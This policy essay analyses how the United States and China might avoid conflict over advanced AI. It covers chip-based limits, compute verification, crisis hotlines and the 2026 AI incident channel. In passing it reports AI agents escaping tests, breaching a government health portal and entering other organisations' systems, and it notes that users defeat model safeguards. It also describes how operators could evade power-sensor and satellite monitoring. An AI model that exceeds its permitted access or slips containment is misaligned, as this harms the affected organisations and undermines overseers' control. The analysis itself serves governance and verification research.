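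The technical obstacle is that training does not reliably make a model follow its specification. Users often get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and in 2026 several developers failed to keep their agents inside a test. Anyone who has a model's weights can also cheaply train it to stop refusing. China would have to know that the rule worked, that nobody had removed it, and that there was no unrestricted copy. A model could also help to build a successor without the rule. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that after a few years of research, developers could probably make the models of that time refuse to violate international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult with more capable models.

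Limits built into chips would not depend on the model behaving well. One proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for later checks or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. More than a year later, Patell and Guest cited an estimate that the technology might still need several years.

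Even a secure chip would need a rule to enforce, and nobody knows how to separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. A model that is good at physics and engineering could help design a weapon even if none of its training was obviously military. Limits broad enough to prevent this would also block much valuable research.

Escrow would penalize a broken promise without controlling what the AI can do. An independent third party would hold American assets and release them only if the United States kept its promise. But if the release date were fixed, the United States could wait, collect its assets and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American developers would keep using the chips remotely, so the host would not need to return them and could seize or destroy them if the United States broke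 its promise.

The host would have to recognise a violation and act before the United States took the chips back by force, which might be hard if the United States had superior AI weapons. American developers would also have to stop the host from stealing the models that ran on the chips. The deposit could lose value over time, because a country made rich by AI could easily replace the chips. Escrow is much easier for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, since a court can decide who is owed the money and order its release.

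A more speculative idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an attack on their owner. Both sides would have a reason to fool such a weapon, the owner so that it could strike first and the enemy so that the weapon stayed locked. A weapon that disables itself over another country's territory would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Another possibility is automatic punishment. Patell and Guest compare this to the Iran agreement, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but Iran was far weaker than the countries that imposed them. A state with a decisive advantage might be able to prevent its own punishment.

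### Checking the computers that a rival declares

China could rely on an American promise about AI much more if it could check what American developers were doing. Similarly, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement to limit AI development is politically possible can depend on whether the parties can verify it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors would first have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are genuine and comply with the rules, then rule out undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A violator would choose whichever part was easier to evade, so good monitoring of known sites achieves little if the violator has a large secret one.

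| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and whether they stay there | Usable now, with the host's permission |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that employees know about | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind | In use, but hard for others to check |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Prevents a large training run | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
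| Power sensors | Undeclared training | Tested on a single chip |
| Recorders on the network | Which data the chips exchange | At the design stage |
| Repeating declared work | False declarations | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | Nearly everything a chip does | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Satellites | Large hidden data centres | Work well only for large sites |

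Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot see what the chips are computing. One solution is for the operator to declare everything its chips have done. Inspectors then repeat a sample of that work on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' available time. Even a small gap could hide a prohibited training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI computing power, and each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If inspectors cannot account for 5% of the site's work over 90 days, that gap is equivalent to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed treaties, the strictest of which would limit a training run to 10²⁴ operations.

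Inspectors could also watch how the chips communicate. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model, but much less to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still answer questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all traffic entering and leaving a group of computers, so that the parties can check it later.

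Inspectors may also be able to detect hidden AI training from a chip's power use. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that nobody had systematically tested whether software could still recognise AI training when an operator tried to disguise it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) described such a test in November. Kimpson clamped a sensor to one chip's power supply, recorded the electric current during permitted work and looked for deviations from this baseline. The method caught nearly all the hidden training, usually within seconds. But an operator who secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording the baseline could make the monitor miss later training. Kimpson also did not test the method against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector, as a government would.

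Security features inside the chips could reveal the most, but each side would have to trust whoever designed and made them, which for China would often mean an American company. Baker and colleagues think that governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one would not ruin the whole system. They expect that violators could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin much sooner, but they work only if enough people know about a violation and at least one of them talks.

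### Looking for hidden computing power

New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Scher and Thiergart consider this more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

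The chips already in circulation are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest but would still be missing about a million.

Satellites can help to find data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. If someone did, they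 cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. They base the 10,000 figure on a single study that used public information, so intelligence agencies may do better.

At the same assumed speed, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month, which would break the two strictest limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list. The two loosest limits allow 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same site about eight years. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could perform that many in less than ten months. A looser limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it also permits more powerful models. Better algorithms make the problem worse, because developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability.

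A violator could also split the work between several small sites or hide it somewhere unusual. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could train large models on the seabed and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the sites.

### When openness raises alarm

Some measures meant to reassure a rival could frighten it instead. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons in special access programmes. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could give Congress more oversight of any such weapons developed with AI, or promise to use them only in response to aggression. Either step might lead China to conclude that the United States was about to acquire such weapons. Changing the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons could have a similar effect. Patell and Guest think the benefits of opening up the secret programmes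 would probably outweigh the risk, because a new weapon is only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

Whether openness helps depends partly on how worried the rival already is. In the case where war costs 0.1, the rival attacks if q is above about 0.17. If it now puts q at 0.10, it will not attack. An inspection with a one-in-five chance of showing that q is really 0.50, and otherwise showing no danger, would then raise the chance of war from zero to 20%. If the rival starts with q at 0.30, it is ready to attack, and an inspection with a 60% chance of showing no danger will probably prevent the war. These numbers leave out the possibility that the two governments respond to bad news by negotiating. Without an inspection, the rival might also discover the danger later, when it has less time to respond peacefully.

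Inspections can also reveal targets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage, such as MAIM, is stable only if each side can see the other's AI projects and reach them. The same information would help a government that wanted to attack. In 1999 American officials admitted that US spies had worked undercover on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq, so China would have reason to suspect foreign inspectors in its data centres.

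American developers have the most secrets to lose because they lead the field. An inspector who learned how they trained their best model could help Chinese developers catch up. Baker and colleagues note that governments have historically insisted on verification methods that do not leak such information, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make such methods possible for AI. A sensor that reported only whether a chip had done its declared work would reveal very little about the model. But it would also leave China unsure how capable the model was, and China's fear of a decisive American advantage depends largely on that capability.

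## International organisations, agreements and crisis channels

If an inspector found and reported an undeclared data centre, somebody would still have to decide what to do about it. Inside a country, a court would decide. Between states, the closest thing to a court is the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Britain can each veto action against themselves. Many scholars of international relations nevertheless think that institutions make violence between states less likely. By institutions they mean organisations, treaties and the habits of consultation that grow up around them.

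### Cooperation without an enforcer

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes two tournaments for which he invited experts to submit computer programs. The programs played a repeated game with the same payoffs as the model of two developers deciding whether to slow down. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won both tournaments. It cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's last move. Axelrod found similar behaviour in the trenches of the First World War, where soldiers who faced the same enemy unit for months often spared each other, until their commanders ordered raids that made this impossible.

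As with the two developers, such cooperation depends on each side expecting to meet the other again and seeing what the other has done. If a player using tit for tat mistakes an honest move for cheating, it retaliates, and two such players can go on punishing each other indefinitely.

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments create institutions largely to overcome problems of this kind. Written rules define cheating, and regular meetings or a shared body help governments detect it. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found evidence that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The discovery helped bring on the crisis of 1994, but it also alerted other governments in time to negotiate. AI companies have a modest equivalent in the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose members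 share information about threats and flaws. Companies need such institutions less than states do because they can also go to court.

Keohane added that one broken promise can damage a government's other agreements. Suppose a government would gain 5 by breaking an AI agreement but lose 4 because its rival would abandon the agreement too. It would break the agreement. If the rival would also cancel a trade deal worth 2 to the government, the loss would rise to 6 and the government would keep the agreement. But linking agreements also means that a quarrel over trade could bring down an AI agreement that both sides had kept.

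Institutions may also make a powerful state less frightening. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) argues that weaker states will resist the winner of a major war less if it accepts rules that limit its own power. After 1945 the United States gave its allies a say in some of its decisions through NATO and other bodies, and they largely accepted its leadership. Patell and Guest propose a narrower promise of restraint, which has the same weakness: a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to keep its word. It would have to accept the rules before it gained that advantage. This might be easier while nobody knew who would lead, because each side would be limiting a winner that might turn out to be its rival. American leaders who felt sure of winning would have less reason to agree.

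Long cooperation can change what governments expect of each other. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), Karl Deutsch and colleagues introduced the idea of a security community, a group of states that expect to settle their disputes without force. They found that states could form one without merging under a single government, as long as their main political values were compatible, they could predict each other's behaviour and they responded to each other's needs.

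Neither the United States nor Britain now expects the other to use force, but that trust took more than a century to build. They limited their warships on the Great Lakes in 1817, but some Americans talked of war with Britain over a Venezuelan border dispute in 1895, and as late as 1930 the American armed forces approved a plan for fighting the British Empire. Trust also affects how allies interpret accidents. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, but there is no sign that Australian leaders saw this as an American attack. If superintelligence is only years away, the United States and China have little time to build such trust.

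### Do institutions only reflect power?

The best-known critic of these theories is John Mearsheimer. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he argued that powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests and ignore those institutions when their interests change. He credited the balance between American and Soviet power, rather than NATO itself, with keeping the peace in Europe during the Cold War, and saw NATO as merely the form that American power took. He also argued that states avoid cooperating both because they fear cheating and because a partner that gains more may later become a stronger enemy.

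Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They agreed that states create institutions out of self-interest, but asked why governments would keep spending money and effort on bodies that made no difference. They argued that information about a rival's forces and intentions is at least as valuable in military affairs as in trade, and that institutions can ease worries about unequal gains by helping states agree on how to divide the gains and check that they receive their agreed share.

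Mearsheimer's argument about unequal gains applies strongly to any agreement that limits AI capabilities. A cap on computing power, for instance, would restrict the leader more than a state that couldn't reach the cap anyway. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The argument applies much less to a channel for reporting accidents. China would gain little competitive advantage from learning that an American AI agent had escaped from a test, as long as the message didn't reveal how the agent worked.

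### The statistical evidence

In *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (1998), Bruce Russett, John Oneal and David Davis tested whether shared membership in international organisations is associated with peace. The title refers to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who hoped that republican government, trade and a federation of states would end war. They studied pairs of states in each year from 1950 to 1985, focusing on pairs that were neighbours or included a major power. For each pair, they counted the organisations both states belonged to and checked whether the two had a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

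Pairs of countries that shared more memberships in international organisations had fewer disputes, even after the researchers allowed for democracy, trade, alliances and relative power. A pair one standard deviation above the average, which usually means it shared more memberships than about five pairs in six, was roughly a quarter less likely to have a dispute in a given year. For example, a 4% risk would fall to about 3%.

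*Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom, 2004) found that the number of shared memberships was a poor guide to peace. Such a count gives a body that sets postal rates the same weight as one that can send mediators to a border, so the paper sorted organisations by what they could do. Some do little more than hold meetings, others have a bureaucracy that carries out policy, and a few can mediate, arbitrate or put pressure on members. Organisations with strong institutions and a security mandate were the most likely to reduce disputes, especially if their members had similar interests.

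In *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace* (2006), Jon Pevehouse and Russett examined the years from 1885 to 2000 and found fewer disputes between states that shared organisations made up mostly of democracies. Other organisations had no comparable effect. Pevehouse and Russett suggest that democratic members make more believable commitments, are better at settling disputes and influence how other members behave.

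All three studies face a selection problem, because states that already get on well join more organisations together. Suppose organisations have no effect on disputes, and the yearly risk of a dispute is 1% for each of 100 friendly pairs of states and 9% for each of 100 hostile pairs. If 80 of the friendly pairs and 20 of the hostile pairs share many memberships, the pairs that share many would still have a lower average risk, at 2.6% a year compared with 7.4% for the rest.

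| Pairs | Friendly | Hostile | Average yearly risk of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many shared memberships | 80 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Few shared memberships | 20 | 80 | 7.4% |

Membership appears to cut the risk by almost two-thirds, although it has no effect. Researchers can reduce this error by comparing pairs with similar alliances and interests, or by measuring memberships before the disputes begin, but they can't observe everything that makes two governments friendly. Governments also sometimes set up an institution because they have just come close to war, which makes the institution look less useful than it is.

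These findings apply more to the United States and Britain than to the United States and China. The first two share NATO, which has a strong security mandate and mostly democratic members, but they would probably be at peace without it. The United States and China both belong to the UN, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). None of these has both the strong institutions and the similar interests that Boehmer and colleagues think matter. Most militarised disputes also stop far short of war, so even a reliable average would be little help in estimating the chance of an attack on a data centre.

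### What made Cold War channels useful

Studying agreements between hostile states avoids part of the selection problem, because friendship cannot explain why they worked. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a letter from Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach the White House. Partly to save time, he later announced on Moscow radio that he was withdrawing the missiles. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals.

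The first hotline was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of interpreting mistakes under pressure. American military linguists watched the Pentagon terminal day and night, and operators tested the link every hour by sending literary passages and other harmless text. The agreement required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but did not specify when a leader had to send one.

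The hotline was useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. This gave Soviet commanders, who could see the planes flying towards the war zone, a harmless explanation for them. Soviet leaders also used the hotline to threaten and mislead. Two days after Johnson's message, Kosygin threatened military action if Israel did not stop fighting. In 1979 Leonid Brezhnev claimed that Afghanistan's government had invited the Soviet troops who had just overthrown and killed its leader.

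In 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. They also promised to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. These duties made the hotline more useful because officials no longer had to decide during an emergency whether it was appropriate to tell the enemy.

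The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships, which had been following each other closely, blocking each other's path and aiming guns or missile launchers in mock attacks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required crews to signal their intentions and made each navy give several days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas. After a collision, the navies exchanged information through their attachés. Officers met every year to review complaints.

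In October 1973, when the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in another Arab-Israeli war, their navies had about 150 vessels in the Mediterranean. They shadowed each other for weeks but never fought. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement may have helped, but both governments also had strong reasons to avoid a battle. Naval officials on both sides valued the agreement, and its annual meetings continued even after the wider relationship collapsed following the invasion of Afghanistan. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), Sean Lynn-Jones attributed this partly to the agreement's low profile and to the naval officers who ran it, who knew the work and had a direct interest in keeping their crews safe.

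The rules were also easy to check, because a captain could see whether a Soviet gun was pointing at his bridge. The agreement was less help where the governments disagreed about the law itself, and it covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow said the Americans needed permission to enter.

### The United States and China begin talking about AI

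President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The American side complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides announced no second meeting. In November 2024, however, the two leaders agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

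Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to improve communication on AI risks at their 2026 summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September, which also produced trade measures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Just before the Washington summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that it took place during trade talks in New York. Officials from the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva two years earlier, so the ministry was evidently counting from the start of the new format.

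On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The next meeting is due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

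In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped to use the talks to prevent misunderstandings, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. China's public summary did not mention model testing or human authority, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

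Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for joint work to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but the account does not mention the incident channel. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China.

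Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is less firmly established. No written statement released after the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and China's foreign ministry mentioned only human control of AI in general. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. A single approval could leave software to choose hundreds of targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

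It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, though officials were still settling the agenda and attendees. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. Neither government is known to have announced a result. The Shenzhen summit produced Trump's and Bessent's statements, but no public text about the channel.

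### What the new channel lacks

The AI channel has much less behind it than its Cold War predecessors had.

| Arrangement | When to use it | Who runs it | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | In an emergency, as leaders see fit | Operators on duty day and night | None |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents and worrying signals on warning systems | The hotline's operators, for urgent messages | Immediate |
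| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous activities and collisions | Naval officers and attachés | Advance notice of dangers, and information after collisions |
| US-China AI channel, 2026 | "Serious" incidents, with no public definition | Not announced | Bessent promises swift alerts, but no rules are public |

Deciding which incidents to report is harder for AI than it was for nuclear accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, suggested in a VOA interview that the governments report cases in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. That would cover many minor intrusions as well as dangerous ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His threshold would produce fewer reports,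 but the first might come only after people had died. The governments could use both thresholds. Technical staff would exchange routine reports, and the worst cases would go to the leaders by a faster route. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would want such a route for anything that affected nuclear command systems.

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a Chinese hospital and Beijing traces it to American AI agents. Chinese leaders at first see a 30% chance that somebody ordered the attack. They think Washington would promptly alert them after 80% of accidents, and would falsely report an accident after 20% of deliberate attacks. An alert would then lower their estimate to about 10%. Without an alert, it would rise to 63%, so an accident that Washington failed to report would look more suspicious than if the channel didn't exist.

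Washington can't send an alert about an accident it hasn't heard of. If Chinese leaders think it would learn of and report only 25% of accidents in time, an alert lowers their estimate of the chance that an incident was deliberate only from 30% to 26%, because Washington would be almost as likely to send one as a cover story. Late discovery is a realistic concern, since Anthropic discovered only in July 2026 that its models had been entering other organisations' systems since April. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California has required large developers to report some kinds of critical safety incident since January 2026, but they report to the state, normally within 15 days. Chinese rules give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but the rules mainly cover harm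 to the operator's own network, not harm that its AI does abroad.

The governments also need to agree on what the recipient of an alert should do. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. For example, an alert might oblige the sender to shut down the agents, keep their records and name an official whom the recipient can contact before retaliating. Each side would want to protect its technical secrets, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well they are protected. The sender could usually identify the affected computers and explain how to stop the agents without revealing how it trained the model.

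Even a well-designed crisis channel fails if one side does not answer. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would speak to them. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China had also suspended the two countries' regular talks on safety at sea in August 2022, in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Moscow, by contrast, had usually kept its naval talks with Washington separate from such disputes.

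The maritime talks resumed in 2024. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit, and reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). They also agreed on the agenda for a working group in 2027. The AI talks have no such routine yet. They are part of the trade negotiations, where the current truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A dispute over tariffs or chips could therefore interrupt them when the two governments most needed to talk.

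A permanent office with regular work could help protect the channel. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, whose staff exchange routine notices about missile tests and other military matters around the clock. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it stopped sending most of the notices the treaty required but said it would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. American and Chinese AI officials could likewise begin with regular notices about minor incidents, so that they already knew each other and the procedure when a serious one occurred.

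## Regime type and the democratic peace

Organisations made up of democracies may look peaceful partly because democracies seldom fight each other anyway, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. Kant expected something like it in 1795, but researchers only began to test it statistically in the 1960s. American and British leaders have to win competitive elections, while the Chinese Communist Party allows no rival to challenge it for power. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect peace between America and Britain, but not between America and China.

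### What the finding covers

The democratic peace is a finding about pairs of states, which researchers call dyads, and does not mean that democracies are peaceful in general. The political scientist R. J. Rummel counted the pairs of states that fought each other in wars between 1816 and 1991. He found 155 pairs of a democracy and a non-democracy, 198 pairs of non-democracies, and no pairs of democracies.

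Such counts depend on definitions. Most researchers call a conflict a war only if it kills at least 1,000 people in battle, and they disagree about how free a country's elections must be before it counts as a democracy. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought at Kargil in 1999, though Pakistan's generals planned the operation. British and Icelandic ships rammed each other during a series of disputes over fishing rights between 1958 and 1976, though both countries were NATO members. Hardly anyone died, so these "cod wars" do not count as wars. If one democracy damaged another's data centre without killing many people, that would not count either.

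War is also rare enough that chance could explain part of the pattern. Suppose that 5% of the pairs of states that might fight are pairs of democracies. If they fought as readily as other pairs, the probability of finding no democratic pairs among 353 independent cases would be less than one in ten million. But the cases are not independent, because a world war adds dozens of pairs at once. If they amount to only 50 independent events, the probability rises to about 8%. Partly for this reason, researchers also study militarised disputes, which are about 30 times as common as wars.

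### Why democracies might spare each other

Kant thought that citizens would be slow to vote for a war because they would have to fight in it and pay for it. His argument can't be the whole explanation, since it would make democracies peaceful towards everyone. Scholars have proposed other theories to explain why democracies are restrained mainly towards each other.

One theory emphasises norms. Politicians who settle their quarrels at home by bargaining and voting may expect the leaders of another democracy to do the same, and so trust them more in a dispute. They have less reason to expect this of a dictator.

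Open debate may help keep the peace by revealing private information. Foreign leaders can better judge how serious a government's threat is by seeing whether the opposition supports it. An elected leader who makes a threat and then backs down may also lose votes, which makes bluffing riskier. Debate also takes time, so democracies in a dispute have less reason to fear a surprise attack from each other.

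Another theory explains the democratic peace by the number of supporters a leader needs. A dictator who loses a war can often survive by keeping a few generals and officials rich. An elected leader needs millions of supporters, too many to buy, so defeat is more dangerous. The theory therefore predicts that elected leaders will choose wars they expect to win and put great effort into winning them, which would make two democracies unattractive targets for each other.

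Rosato (2003), in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory*, accepted that democracies rarely fight each other but doubted that any of these mechanisms explained why. He examined the 108 wars that states fought against colonies and other peoples outside the state system between 1815 and 1975. Liberal democracies took part in 66 of them, although only a handful of liberal democracies existed for much of that time. He argued that few of these wars were fought in self-defence or to spread freedom. France, for instance, invaded Tunisia in 1881 because it feared that Italy would eventually take it. Rosato also argued that elected leaders are not especially accountable to peace-loving voters, and that democracies can mobilise quickly and attack by surprise.

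Kinsella (2005), in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, replied that much of this criticism misses the point, because the theory is about how democracies treat each other. A colonial war against people whom the coloniser did not regard as fellow democrats is weak evidence against it. *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace* adds that most versions of the theory describe tendencies. A single democracy that ignored its own norms abroad would refute only the claim that democracies always follow them. The paper also criticises how Rosato selected his cases.

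These replies deal well with the colonial wars but are less convincing about American covert action against elected governments during the Cold War, including those of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, which Rosato also cites. Defenders of the theory can say that these operations were not wars and that Washington doubted the governments would stay democratic. But sabotage of an AI project would probably be covert too, and leaders can easily persuade themselves that a government they want to harm is not a real democracy.

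### How strong the statistical evidence is

John Oneal and Bruce Russett did much of the best-known work on pairs of states. They assumed that peace depends mainly on the less democratic state in a pair, since it has fewer domestic limits on using force. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), which covers more than a century up to 1992, they controlled for trade, alliances, distance and relative power. When the less democratic state's democracy score was one standard deviation above average, the pair was roughly a third less likely to have a militarised dispute in a given year than when the score was average. A wide gap between the two states' scores made disputes more likely.

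A reduction of a third is modest compared with the near absence of wars between democracies in Rummel's count. Both results can be right if democracies quarrel with each other fairly often but stop before many people die.

Researchers cannot assign systems of government to countries at random, so some unmeasured cause might produce both democracy and peace. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) calculated that such a factor would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to overturn the finding that democracies are more peaceful with each other. By this measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

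This makes it unlikely that researchers have overlooked something. However, the calculation takes their classification of governments as given and does not identify which feature of democracy matters. *A Differentiated View on the Interplay Between Democratic and Territorial Peace Theory* offers some evidence on that. It confirms that pairs of democracies are less prone to conflict than other pairs, but finds that checks between the branches of government stop mattering once the analysis includes social accountability, meaning the ability of citizens, associations and the media to hold a government to account. If this is right, a free press and active citizens may do more to keep the peace than a powerful legislature.

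### Asking voters about a preventive strike

Survey experiments avoid the problem of hidden causes because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, told British and American respondents about a country close to developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not, and all were asked whether they would support a military strike to stop the programme. In Britain, 34% supported a strike if the country was not a democracy and 21% if it was. In the United States, the figures were 53% and 42%.

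People saw the democracy as less threatening and thought attacking it was more immoral. They did not expect the attack to be much more expensive or more likely to fail. This supports the theory about norms and trust more than Kant's argument about the costs of war.

The experiment is the closest anyone has come to asking voters about a preventive attack on a foreign AI project. It suggests American leaders would face less opposition at home for bombing a Chinese data centre than for bombing a British one. But even when the target was a democracy, about two in five Americans supported the strike. The respondents were considering an imaginary country with no nuclear weapons, and might have been more cautious about one that could retaliate.

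Critics have argued that American respondents hear "democracy" and imagine a mostly white country, so the experiments really measure racial bias. In *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed the critics' data. Democracy reduced support for a strike by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when respondents were told nothing about the population's race, and by 0.25 points when they were told its race. The difference could easily have arisen by chance. Respondents were also not significantly more willing to attack a country described as mostly non-white. A second, larger survey came closer to supporting the critics, but its result was also not significant by the usual standard.

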